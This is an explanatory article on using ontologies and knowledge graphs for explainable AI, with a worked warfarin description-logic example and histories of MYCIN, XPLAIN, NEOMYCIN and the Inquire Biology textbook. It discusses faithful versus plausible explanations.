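# Ontologies and knowledge graphs as a basis for explainable AI

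## What ontologies and knowledge graphs are, and what an explanation needs from them

In computer science, an ontology is a formal statement of a domain's concepts, their relations and the rules that hold among them. A knowledge graph is a set of facts about particular things, usually written in the vocabulary of an ontology. Search engines, banks and biologists use the two together to combine data from many sources and answer questions from it. Both are also used in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who receive them. Nobody can read an argument from the many numerical weights that a neural network uses to turn an input into an output, but a program that works from written statements can at least show those statements to its users.

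Long before "knowledge graph" became a common term, the expert systems of the 1970s, which were rule-based advice programs, could print the rules they had applied. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in their long tutorial *Knowledge Graphs*, trace the phrase back to at least 1972, though it caught on only after Google announced a product of that name in 2012. By then deep learning was on the rise, and so was the demand for explanations. In *On the Integration of Knowledge Graphs into Deep Learning Models*, Futia and Vetrò (2020) observed that most methods for explaining neural networks served experts who could handle the mathematics, and proposed using the symbols of an ontology as a common language for everyone else.

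Whether explicit knowledge can do that job depends on what counts as explaining an answer, which is easier to settle with an example.

### The warfarin example

Suppose that a small medical knowledge base contains four statements, here in the notation of description logic:

```
Warfarin ⊑ Anticoagulant
Anticoagulant ⊑ ∃increasesRiskOf.Bleeding
takes(Ana, w1)
Warfarin(w1)
```

The last two lines are facts. Ana takes a drug labelled w1, and w1 is a warfarin. Each fact is a triple, a statement with a subject, a relation and an object: "Ana, takes, w1" and "w1, type, Warfarin". Because w1 is the object of the first triple and the subject of the second, the two join into a graph, with Ana, w1 and Warfarin as nodes and the relations as labelled arrows between them.

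That is already a very small knowledge graph, at least under the inclusive definition used by Hogan and colleagues. They define a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, and concede that this definition is contentious. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which every edge (h, r, t) asserts that relation r holds between head entity h and tail entity t, and an ontology assigns the nodes their types.

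The first two lines are axioms, the logical statements that make up an ontology. The sign ⊑ means "is a subclass of", so the first axiom means that every warfarin is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. The expression ∃increasesRiskOf.Bleeding is the class of all things that increase the risk of at least one bleeding, and the second axiom puts every anticoagulant in that class. Hogan and colleagues stress that an ontology fixes a convention. For example, the Olympics count as an event in an ontology that allows an event to have several venues, but not in one that requires exactly one. Whoever wrote these axioms made a similar choice in treating risk as a relation between a drug and a bleeding.

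Description logics are a family of logics for defining concepts out of individuals (Ana, w1), classes (Warfarin) and relations (takes). They began as fragments of first-order logic, restricted so that a program can always determine whether one statement follows from others. The warfarin example fits inside EL, a lightweight description logic in which reasoning takes polynomial time. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) note in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* that EL is widely used for biomedical ontologies.

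The conclusion takes two steps:

1. w1 is a warfarin, and every warfarin is an anticoagulant. So w1 is an anticoagulant.
2. w1 is an anticoagulant, and every anticoagulant increases the risk of some bleeding. So w1 increases the risk of some bleeding.

Both results are entailments, statements that must be true whenever the axioms and facts are true. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines entailment similarly: graph A entails graph B if B is true in every possible state of the world in which A is true. A program that computes entailments is called a reasoner. Here, the reasoner adds the triple "w1, type, Anticoagulant" to the knowledge base without anyone having entered it.

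W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, maintains the three standards that most systems of this kind use. RDF is a data model in which every statement is a triple. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds a vocabulary for axioms and rests on description logic. SPARQL is a query language, in which a query is a pattern of triples with gaps and the answer lists the ways of filling the gaps. This query asks which of Ana's drugs increase the risk of a bleeding:

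```
SELECT ?drug WHERE {
  :Ana :takes ?drug .
  ?drug a [ a owl:Restriction ;
            owl:onProperty :increasesRiskOf ;
            owl:someValuesFrom :Bleeding ] .
}
```

The question mark marks a gap, the letter "a" is shorthand for "is of type", and the part in square brackets writes the class ∃increasesRiskOf.Bleeding in OWL's vocabulary. The query returns nothing over the two stored facts alone, because bleeding appears in neither. With a reasoner, it returns w1. Hogan and colleagues give a parallel case from tourism. Their data contain a food festival at a venue in Santiago, but a query for festivals located in the city returns nothing until someone adds that a food festival is a festival and that an event has the same location as its venue.

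A more obvious version of the warfarin query has one variable for the drug and another for the bleeding. It would return nothing even with the reasoner, because each variable has to match something named in the data, and no particular bleeding is named here. So an empty result may be due only to how the query is written.

### What does not follow

It does not follow that Ana will bleed, because all four statements can be true without her ever bleeding, as happens with many patients on warfarin. It does not even follow that she is at raised risk. The entailment concerns w1, and no axiom connects a drug's risks to the person who takes it. OWL can express this connection as a chain of relations (whoever takes something that increases the risk of a bleeding is at risk of that bleeding), but somebody has to write it. Human readers supply the missing step without noticing, so an explanation can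 look complete to them even when the knowledge base lacks that step.

Read literally, the second axiom means that a bleeding exists as soon as anyone takes warfarin, because the sign ∃ stands for "there is at least one". Modellers can avoid this by letting the class Bleeding include bleeds that may never happen, but a reader can't tell from the four lines whether they have done so. Confalonieri and Guizzardi warn more generally that an ontology used to explain something else is not necessarily easy to understand and may itself need explaining. They favour ontological unpacking, a technique that sets out what in the world would make each statement of a model true.

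Suppose that Ana also takes a drug d2, about which the graph contains no other information. The query does not return d2, but this does not show that d2 is safe, because OWL works under the open-world assumption, which treats a statement missing from the knowledge base as unknown, not false. Many classical databases make the closed-world assumption and treat whatever they do not contain as false. Hogan and colleagues describe a compromise in which an organisation declares part of the graph closed because it knows that the data there, such as a flight schedule, are complete. A hospital pharmacy might do the same for its list of anticoagulants. Without such a declaration, the message "no bleeding risk found" for d2 correctly reports the search result but misleadingly suggests that the drug is safe.

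The reasoner's limits can also leave a gap. When all of OWL's features are combined, entailment is undecidable, meaning that no program can halt with the correct answer on every input. Practical reasoners therefore either accept only restricted ontologies or accept any ontology and miss some entailments. Simple if-then rules, for instance, cannot fully capture "some" classes like the one in the second axiom. Hogan and colleagues suggest the restricted languages for medicine, where a missed entailment may do harm. Under the RDF standard, the builder may make all, some or none of the entailed information available to users.

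### What, why, why not, what if

A person who receives an answer may want to know several things about it, and the warfarin example deals with them unequally well.

"What?" is the easy one. Which of Ana's drugs increase the risk of bleeding? The query returns w1.

The knowledge base can also be used to explain why w1 is on the list: w1 is a warfarin, every warfarin is an anticoagulant, and every anticoagulant increases the risk of bleeding. These three of the four statements are enough to derive the claim about w1, and the claim no longer follows if any of them is removed. Logicians call such a minimal sufficient set a justification. A patient might then ask why anticoagulants increase the risk of bleeding, which the knowledge base cannot answer. The rationale for the second axiom is that slower clotting lets a wound bleed for longer, but the axiom does not include this reason.

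A "why not?" question, such as why d2 is missing from the list, is harder to answer. A reasoner can establish only that nothing in the knowledge base entails that d2 belongs there. It could prove that d2 doesn't belong if the ontology contained an axiom that excluded it, such as one placing it in a class of drugs that carry no bleeding risk. It could also search for the smallest addition that would put d2 on the list, such as the fact that d2 is an anticoagulant. This kind of search is called abduction, and Confalonieri and Guizzardi count it among the less standard tasks of a reasoner. The result gives information about the knowledge base but doesn't establish whether d2 is dangerous.

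The example can answer only one of two kinds of "what if" question. To see what would follow if w1 turned out not to be warfarin, we can delete that fact and run the reasoner again, and the conclusion becomes unknown. But we can't work out what would happen if Ana took half the dose, because the example has no doses, no probabilities and no account of what happens in the body.

That gap bears on a large claim made for explicit knowledge. In the preface to *Knowledge Graphs for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, Tiddi, Lécué and Hitzler (2020) describe structured knowledge as designed to capture causation, whereas machine learning captures correlation. The warfarin example gives reason to doubt this. If we rename increasesRiskOf to p7 throughout, both steps of the derivation still go through, because a reasoner works on the form of the axioms. Only a reader who knows the English words gets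 the causal content. Confalonieri and Guizzardi agree that most explanation methods neglect causes, but they found only a few attempts to model causality inside an ontology, at least one of which its authors call incomplete. An ontology can contain causal knowledge if someone adds it, and adding it is most of the work.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

So far the reasoner has produced the answer. Suppose instead that a hospital trains a neural network on old patient records, and the network rates Ana's risk of bleeding as high. A separate program then looks her up in the knowledge base and prints: "Ana takes warfarin. Warfarin is an anticoagulant. Anticoagulants increase the risk of bleeding."

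Each sentence is true, and the reasoning from warfarin to bleeding is valid, but the network may not have used Ana's medication at all. The rating may have depended on her age, or on the code of a ward whose patients bled often in the training data. Logic cannot rule this out, because entailment is a relation between statements and does not show which process produced the rating. Finding that out requires an experiment on the network, which means removing warfarin from Ana's record, running the network again and checking whether the rating drops. A drop would show that the medication affected the rating, but not that it did so in the way the printed text describes. The network might have learned to treat warfarin as a sign of old age and heart trouble.

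An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. It is post-hoc if someone builds it from outside a finished model, after the model has given its answer. The text about Ana is post-hoc and plausible, but its faithfulness is unknown until someone does the experiment. A post-hoc explanation may well be faithful, but the way it is built doesn't guarantee that.

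Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, describe an image classifier that recognized horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in the data. Someone could have used an ontology of animals to explain each correct answer by the horse's hooves and mane. Those explanations would have described horses accurately but not how the classifier recognized them, so they would have given no warning that it might fail on a horse picture without the watermark.

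Researchers disagree about whether to call such texts explanations. According to Schramm and colleagues, Ilaria Tiddi and Stefan Schlobach's survey of knowledge graphs in explainable machine learning includes methods that rationalise a model's decision through external reasoning, independently of how the model reached it. Schramm and colleagues use a narrower definition. For them, a model whose workings people can follow counts as a faithful explanation of itself, an external method has to be shown to be faithful, and reasoning that ignores the model's decision process is not an explanation. The wider usage has some merit, because the three sentences help a doctor who wants to know whether Ana is really at risk, wherever the rating came from. But they are evidence about Ana, and a doctor who mistakes them for an account of the network will trust its rating of the next patient for the wrong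 reason.

Measuring plausibility involves asking people, while measuring faithfulness requires examining or manipulating the system. One chapter of *Knowledge Graphs for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys with 150 people on software that turns RDF, OWL and SPARQL into English. Using these texts, people without domain expertise interpreted a system's actions with more than 91% of the accuracy of domain experts. This is good evidence that people understand the sentences, but not that the sentences match the process behind an answer. Another chapter warns that explanations may create a false sense of control and transparency.

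Researchers have mostly not measured even the plausibility of explanations. Maddalena, Baião and colleagues reviewed 31 articles on ontologies and explainable AI in *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias* (March 2026). They considered 17 relevant to how an ontology affects the expressiveness of explanations or users' understanding of them, but said most of the literature lacked systematic studies with users. They also cite one article's comparison of predictive performance as a sign of greater user trust. Such a comparison doesn't measure trust, because users can distrust or misread a model that predicts well.

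A reasoner's answers are easier to explain faithfully, but the explanation may not be a trace, meaning a record of the steps the program took. Many reasoners test an entailment indirectly, by assuming that the conclusion is false and looking for a contradiction. The two-step derivation for w1 would not show those steps, but it is still faithful in a useful sense because it names the statements the answer depends on. Anyone can check this by deleting one of those statements and running the reasoner again.

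### Where the explicit knowledge sits

How far an explanation can be faithful thus depends heavily on what part the explicit knowledge plays in the system.

An ontology or knowledge graph may compute the answer, as in the original warfarin example. The statements that produced the conclusion then also explain it, and they only need to be selected and phrased well. If the answer is wrong, a statement is wrong or missing, or the reasoner has a fault, and someone can find the error.

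An ontology may instead help describe a learned model. A neural network or other statistical model computes the answer, and the ontology provides terms for its inputs, internal parts or outputs. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe a method that imitates an opaque loan classifier with a decision tree and uses an ontology to steer the tree towards more general concepts, which made the trees easier for people to understand. However, the tree may not follow the classifier closely, and the ontology's terms may not fit. The same paper includes an example of poorly fitting terms, apparently unintentionally. To adapt a heart-attack prediction for lay readers, its toy ontology replaces "asymptomatic chest pain" and "upsloping peak segment" (a feature of a heart tracing) with the more general "high blood pressure". Doctors don't define high blood pressure by either feature, so the patient would read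 about a condition that had no part in the explanation for the expert.

Explicit knowledge may instead supply evidence to a learned model. A program fetches triples from a knowledge graph and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. If the graph also holds provenance, a record of where each statement came from, a user can trace the triples to their sources. But a language model also has parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights during training. The fact that warfarin causes bleeding very likely appeared many times in its training data, so the model could answer correctly without using the triples shown to the user. As in the hospital example, one can test this by changing the triples and checking whether the answer changes.

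Surveys of the field tend to sort the work differently. Confalonieri and Guizzardi distinguish three roles for ontologies, as shared reference models for designing explainable systems, as a basis for common-sense reasoning, and as a way to make explanations more general or more specific to suit the reader. *The Role of Ontologies and Knowledge in Explainable AI*, a journal special issue's editorial by Confalonieri, Kutz and colleagues, divides the issue's papers into those that propose ontologies for describing explainable systems and those that build systems on logic from the start. Only the editorial's division comes close to addressing what produced the answer. The three roles describe what an ontology can do for an explanation, and an ontology could fill any of them whether or not the explanation is faithful.

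### What explicit knowledge costs

Even if explanations are most secure when explicit knowledge computes the answer, people build systems in other ways, mainly because somebody has to write that knowledge down. The warfarin example covers only one drug and one harm, and it already lacks an axiom about patients, a rationale, doses and any information on d2. In general, according to Futia and Vetrò, hand-coded symbolic systems can be inspected but cope badly with noise and do not apply where the data are ambiguous, while deep learning extracts regularities from raw data but nobody can say in plain terms what it has extracted.

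Aligning a model's data with the concepts of an ontology also takes labour, and Confalonieri and Guizzardi call it one of the main challenges. A dedicated ontology for each dataset fits best but may take too much time to build. Mapping the data to an existing general ontology still requires human supervision and manual adjustment, and they know of no blueprint for doing it. Builders can now have language models generate the triples, which *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* lists as one method of extraction. This makes writing triples less work but shifts some of the labour to checking them, because a triple from a language model looks exactly like one from a pharmacist unless somebody has recorded its provenance.

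The advantage of explicit knowledge is that people can read and correct it. If some anticoagulant were found not to increase the risk of bleeding, a pharmacist could amend the second axiom, and every conclusion that rested on it would change at the next run. Nobody can edit what a neural network has learned about anticoagulants with comparable assurance about what else will change. However, learned representations have broader coverage. They can support a guess about d2 based on its resemblance to other drugs, while the reasoner can derive nothing about it.

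A system can also keep the graph but lose its readability. Schramm and colleagues report that early programs that learned rules from such data remained fully comprehensible, but many later ones turned the nodes and relations into vectors of numbers, which no human can read at scale. The use of a knowledge graph is therefore weak evidence that a system can explain itself. The trade-off is between knowledge that people must first write down but can then inspect and repair, and learned representations that cover more but are hard to read. How large this trade-off is in practice depends on how much of the domain people have already written down and how much of that the system uses to produce its answer.

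## MYCIN and XPLAIN: explaining advice from rules

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a serious infection and which antibiotics to give. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s. They wrote down the judgement of medical experts as if-then rules, which the program used both to reach its advice and to explain it. MYCIN's explanations therefore came from the process that produced its advice, unlike the text printed for the hospital's neural network. Critics, including some who had helped to build MYCIN, still found a gap in its explanations.

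### How MYCIN reasoned and answered questions

Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the program's explanations in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper. One of their sample rules reads, in slightly simplified English:

```
IF    the organism's gram stain is negative, and
      the organism is a coccus (round)
THEN  there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria
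```

A Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. The certainty factor, 0.8, expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Programmers built every rule from a set of 60 elementary functions, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into English, including rules that experts added later.

MYCIN chained its rules backwards, which means that it started from a goal and looked for rules whose conclusions would settle it. In one consultation, the goal was to identify an organism labelled ORGANISM-1. Rule 3 could settle this, but one of its conditions required the organism's category, so finding the category became a new goal. Rule 37 could settle the category, but only if MYCIN knew whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule reached a conclusion about that, so MYCIN asked the doctor. It kept a record of its goals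 and rules in a "history tree", part of which looked like this:

```
Goal: identity of ORGANISM-1
  Rule 9: failed
  Rule 3: needs the category
    Goal: category of ORGANISM-1
      Rule 37: needs the origin of the infection
        Goal: was the infection hospital-acquired?
          no rules, so ask the doctor (question 15)
```

WHY moved up this tree and HOW moved down it. Instead of answering question 15, the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help to determine the category of ORGANISM-1. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection had also begun outside the hospital, Rule 37 would give strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli. A second WHY led one level up, to Rule 3 and the organism's identity.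 The doctor then asked HOW MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative. MYCIN cited Rule 27, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor asked the same about the gram stain, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

These answers are faithful traces because MYCIN took them directly from the record of its run. The record also made some "why not?" questions easy to answer. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* shows a consultation where the user asked whether MYCIN had considered steroids. MYCIN replied that Rule 543 could have used that information, but that the relevant condition was already known to be false. Unlike the reasoner asked about d2, MYCIN could name the rule that might have fired and the condition that stopped it.

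### Why a trace does not show that a rule is sound

Clancey found the gap when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a tutoring program, GUIDON. One rule was that patients under 8 should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. A trace can show a student that this rule fired, but not why it is sensible, because the knowledge base doesn't contain the rationale. The missing rationale is that tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

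A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule. If the infection may kill the child, stained teeth matter less, and the doctor may prescribe the drug anyway. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. MYCIN recommended treating one dangerous bacterium with carbenicillin and a second antibiotic of a different type. The two drugs are combined because they reinforce each other, but the rule did not mention this.

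William Swartout, then at MIT, had a simple account of how such reasons go missing. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) argued that programmers use the reasons when they write a program but leave them out of the code, because the program runs correctly without them. A cook can likewise bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. (Swartout called such rationales "justifications", though not in the logicians' sense.)

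When Clancey's group asked doctors to defend rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't. Other times, they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly didn't normally go through those steps. Clancey suspected that some experts had never learned the full causal explanation. If so, they couldn't have supplied the rationale for some rules, and adding it to a knowledge base takes research as well as better record-keeping.

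A rationale can also be convincing but false. For a long time, medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. According to Clancey, biologists have discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

The rules also did not show what each condition was for. Rule 535 has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the last is evidence for the bacteria named in the conclusion. The first three set the context, and their order makes MYCIN determine whether the patient has meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. MYCIN's English translation of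 the rule presented all five conditions in the same way. The knowledge base lacked the hierarchy of diseases and organisms that justifies the order of the conditions. It did not even state that E. coli is a bacterium, the kind of statement an ontology begins with.

Even the certainty factors were hard to interpret. Clancey found that they generally combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment, so a doctor would have been wrong to read 0.8 as a probability.

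### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons when the program is written

Swartout tried to capture the reasons while the program was being written, which is when they usually get lost. His test case was MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis is a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. A toxic dose is only slightly larger than an effective one, so doctors give less to patients who are unusually sensitive to it.

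The old Advisor produced explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, it reported that it set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75" and added hypercalcemia to a list. These explanations were faithful to the code, including its bookkeeping, but didn't explain why calcium matters. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer the question himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

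A programmer could have typed in such answers beforehand, but Swartout (1981) pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that somebody can then change the code and forget to change the text. His system, XPLAIN, generated the Advisor's code from more general medical knowledge and recorded how it did so.

Some of that knowledge was in a domain model, which contained facts about causes and effects and a classification of them. The part below is about automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker.

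```
more digitalis        →  higher automaticity
low blood potassium   →  higher automaticity
high blood calcium    →  higher automaticity
higher automaticity   →  ventricular fibrillation (dangerous)
```

Ventricular fibrillation is a chaotic heart rhythm that can kill. The model contains no advice about what to do. Swartout compared it to what medical students learn in class during their first two years, before they learn procedures by watching experienced doctors. XPLAIN kept the procedures separately, as domain principles, which are general methods with gaps for the facts. This one, slightly simplified, deals with side effects:

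- Goal: anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- Pattern: some finding in the patient causes a dangerous change, and more of the drug causes the same change.
- Method: if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise, keep it as it is.

An automatic programmer, which Swartout called the Writer, then turned goals into code:

1. It started with the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into narrower goals, such as "anticipate digitalis toxicity".
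2. For each goal it chose the most specific principle that fitted. Here that was the principle above, with digitalis as the drug.
3. It searched the domain model for findings that matched the pattern. High calcium and low potassium both matched, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation, as can more digitalis.
4. It copied the method once for each finding, which gave one check for calcium and another for potassium.
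5. It combined the checks and continued to break down the remaining goals until it reached built-in operations such as multiplication.

Combining the checks also required medical knowledge, because a patient could have both high calcium and low potassium. The Writer used the domain model to check that neither finding caused the other, since otherwise the program would reduce the dose twice for a single problem. It also checked that the two effects were at least additive. Both conditions held, so it put the checks in sequence, and a patient with both findings received two reductions. It required each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

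The whole process left behind a tree that ran from "administer digitalis" down to the arithmetic, together with the facts that had matched each pattern. XPLAIN produced its rationales from this refinement record. When the finished Advisor requested the patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why?", the reply had three parts, slightly reworded here:

| Part of the reply | Where XPLAIN found it |
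|---|---|
| The system is trying to anticipate digitalis toxicity. | The goal one level up in the refinement record |
| Low potassium raises automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. More digitalis raises automaticity too. | The principle's pattern, with the matching facts from the domain model |
| So if potassium is low, the system lowers the dose. | The principle's method, filled in for potassium |

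If the doctor then asked the same question about calcium, the reply was shorter and pointed out the parallel with potassium, because XPLAIN kept track of what it had already explained. XPLAIN also hid bookkeeping steps from doctors, though a programmer could ask to see them.

This rationale is faithful in a different way from a MYCIN trace, because it gives the causal facts that led the Writer to put the calcium check into the program. While advising on a patient, the program only compared a number with a threshold and multiplied, without reasoning about automaticity. If someone deleted the arrow from calcium to automaticity and ran the Writer again, the new program would no longer contain the check. If the explanation were text typed in by hand, editing it would not change the check.

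XPLAIN could also report the arithmetic. In one example, the patient's calcium level was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. The arrows in the domain model have no numbers, and where the program needed a constant for the strength of an effect, XPLAIN prompted the developer for one. A doctor could therefore learn why high calcium called for a lower dose, but not why the threshold was 11 or why the dose should fall by a fifth.

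Having to supply reasons exposed a mistake. The old Advisor multiplied the dose by 0.67 for patients with myxedema, a thyroid disease, because its developers had classed the disease as something that makes people more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout built the domain model, myxedema failed the test for effects that add up. He checked the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belonged in the part of the program that dealt with excretion. The old program's trace had correctly showed the multiplication by 0.67, but it contained no sign that the step rested on a misunderstanding.

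XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the Advisor, but not the routines for judging whether the drug was working. It also could not explain the tests it used to combine checks. Swartout had treated these tests as a matter for programmers, but he conceded that doctors might well ask whether two effects add up. He spent most of his effort deciding how to represent the medical knowledge, and found the automatic programming relatively easy after that.

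### NEOMYCIN: explaining the order of the questions

A doctor might also ask why a program considers one possibility before another. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which reflected only when somebody had entered them. If it considered alcoholism before steroids, this was because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. An explanation based on a doctor's diagnostic plan would have been plausible but false, since MYCIN had no such plan at that level. Clancey and his colleagues had to change how the program reasoned before it could give that explanation truthfully.

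The result was NEOMYCIN, which kept medical knowledge apart from diagnostic strategy. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) describe its explanations in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*. The strategy consisted of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules for carrying them out, all stated without reference to medicine. One metarule was to ask about any feature that would characterize the finding under consideration.

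In one example, a 42-year-old woman called Mary had a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asked how severe the headache was. When asked WHY, it explained that it was trying to characterize the information it had just obtained, and that severity is a characterizing feature of headache. The user could also request an abstract version, which stated the same principle without mentioning headache. Later, NEOMYCIN asked whether Mary had recently been in hospital. It explained that it was looking generally into her medical history and had more general questions to ask. MYCIN would instead have cited a particular rule about a particular diagnosis.

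These explanations covered only the decisions that the metarules controlled. Other choices were still made in ordinary program code, and Hasling and colleagues had to rewrite two functions in that code as tasks and metarules before NEOMYCIN could explain them. They left the rationales for the metarules, and for their order, to future work. Rebuilding MYCIN's knowledge took many hours of consultation with the original rule authors, an early sign of how much work large knowledge bases take.

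A readable system can explain only what somebody has represented in it. Clancey had once labelled his printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." Adding a layer of reasons lets a system explain more, but its explanations still stop somewhere. The account of tetracycline could continue from stained teeth to the chemistry of bone and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought that most people would be satisfied with the explanation about teeth, so the builder has to judge what readers already know and how deep an understanding they need.

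### What the builders tested

The evidence for XPLAIN's and NEOMYCIN's explanations amounts to demonstrations. Swartout held his sessions with students and fellows on the old Advisor, before XPLAIN, and did not formally analyse the transcripts. His claim that XPLAIN gave better explanations rests on comparing printed examples. These show what each program could print, but neither Swartout nor Hasling and colleagues measured whether explanations helped doctors understand advice or reject bad advice. Hasling and colleagues do mention trials in one sentence, without numbers, and report that people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy, which is awkward for a system meant as the basis for teaching students.

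*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on the history of MYCIN, reports that 200 physicians surveyed ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. Some of MYCIN's replies were inadequate. When the Stanford group examined some of these in 1979 and 1980, they found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had come up earlier. MYCIN had no model of either. Users could add a number to WHY to get a summary of several rules at once, but Wallis and Shortliffe report that they seldom did.

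## Inquire Biology: a textbook that answers questions from a knowledge base

Unlike the builders of XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN, the developers of Inquire Biology tried to measure whether their explanations helped anyone, by giving students a quiz. Inquire was an iPad edition of *Campbell Biology*, a popular introductory college textbook. *Inquire Biology* (Chaudhri, Cheng and colleagues, 2013) describes how students could type a question in ordinary English or select a passage, and a reasoner would work out an answer from a knowledge base. The prototype came out of Project Halo, an attempt to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. Vulcan, a company started by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, funded the project, and the research institute SRI International took part from 2003 to 2013.

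Students use Inquire to learn about cells, so its answers are themselves the explanations, whereas a doctor who typed WHY into MYCIN was asking about the program's reasoning. An Inquire answer can still misrepresent the process that produced it, and it can also get the biology wrong.

### How biologists encoded the textbook

In Halo's pilot phase, specialists in knowledge representation wrote the axioms, which was impractical for whole textbooks. SRI's knowledge-authoring system, AURA, let biologists write most of them as concept graphs. Chaudhri, Elenius and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative analysis of knowledge representation and reasoning requirements*, give the example of a eukaryotic cell, the kind found in plants and animals:

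```
Eukaryotic cell        -- has part -->   Ribosome
Eukaryotic cell        -- has part -->   Nucleus
Eukaryotic cell        -- has part -->   Eukaryotic chromosome
Eukaryotic chromosome  -- is inside -->  Nucleus
```

The graph represents one axiom: every eukaryotic cell has a ribosome, a nucleus and a chromosome, and the chromosome is inside that same nucleus. Most description logics can express that the cell has a nucleus and that its chromosome is inside a nucleus, but not that these are the same nucleus. To keep reasoning decidable, they allow only tree-shaped descriptions, where at most one arrow leads into each node, and here two arrows lead into the nucleus. AURA used a language close to full first-order logic, so its knowledge base loses some content when translated into OWL.

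AURA also had to track inherited parts. Every cell has a chromosome, and a eukaryotic cell has a eukaryotic chromosome. A reasoner given only those two statements can't determine whether they refer to the same chromosome or to two different ones. AURA gave each part a name that depends on its cell, roughly "the chromosome of cell x", and recorded that the two chromosomes were the same.

The biologists worked through the text in three steps. They decided which sentences mattered for answering questions, rewrote each as a statement that is always true, and chose the concepts and relations to encode it. The second step was often awkward. The statement that many cells produce a cell wall is no use as an axiom, so they looked for a class without exceptions and wrote that all plant cells produce one. The protoplast then caused a problem, because the textbook defines it as a plant cell without a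 cell wall. It would have inherited the wall as a subclass of plant cell, so the biologists made it a subclass of cell and had to record its connection to plant cells in some other way.

Chaudhri and colleagues concede that almost every universal statement in biology has exceptions. Even the rule that eukaryotic cells have a nucleus fails for some of them. Where no suitable class was found, the knowledge base ignores the exceptions, so an answer can follow from the axioms and still be wrong about a particular cell.

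### From a question to an answer

One of the questions AURA could handle was "What is the relationship between DNA and a gene?" It arrived at an answer as follows:

1. AURA's language module matched the sentence to a template, "What is the relationship between X and Y?", with DNA molecule as X and gene as Y.
2. The knowledge base contained statements about all DNA molecules but no individual one, so AURA created a sample molecule to reason about.
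3. It applied the axioms to the sample. The molecule has a DNA strand as a part, and the strand has a gene as a part. Since that was the concept it was looking for, the search could stop there.
4. There are usually several such chains, so AURA ranked them with rules of thumb, such as looking at subclass links first and preferring structural relations.
5. Inquire displayed the answer with links.

In the warfarin example, a query for the bleeding itself returned nothing because the data named no particular bleeding. Creating a sample individual solves this problem. AURA generated an individual for each part that the axioms required, so the search could find those parts.

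The result is a path explanation, a chain of triples that links the subject of a question to the answer. The explanation is faithful because it is the chain the search found. But it doesn't include the rules of thumb, so a student couldn't tell why AURA had preferred that chain to another.

Students could follow the links to learn more about the concepts in an answer. *Inquire for iPad*, a 2011 poster by Spaulding, Overholtzer and colleagues, shows key terms that open a short definition, then a full glossary page with the concept's structure, functions and superclasses. AURA also generated these pages, along with concept graphs that students could browse. When a student highlighted a passage, Inquire suggested questions about it, so the student didn't have to guess what wording AURA could interpret.

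To answer a comparison question, such as how an integral protein differs from a peripheral one, AURA compiled everything it could derive about each, compared the two descriptions and summarised the result. If the biologists had encoded a function for one protein but forgotten it for the other, the omission could appear in the answer as a biological difference.

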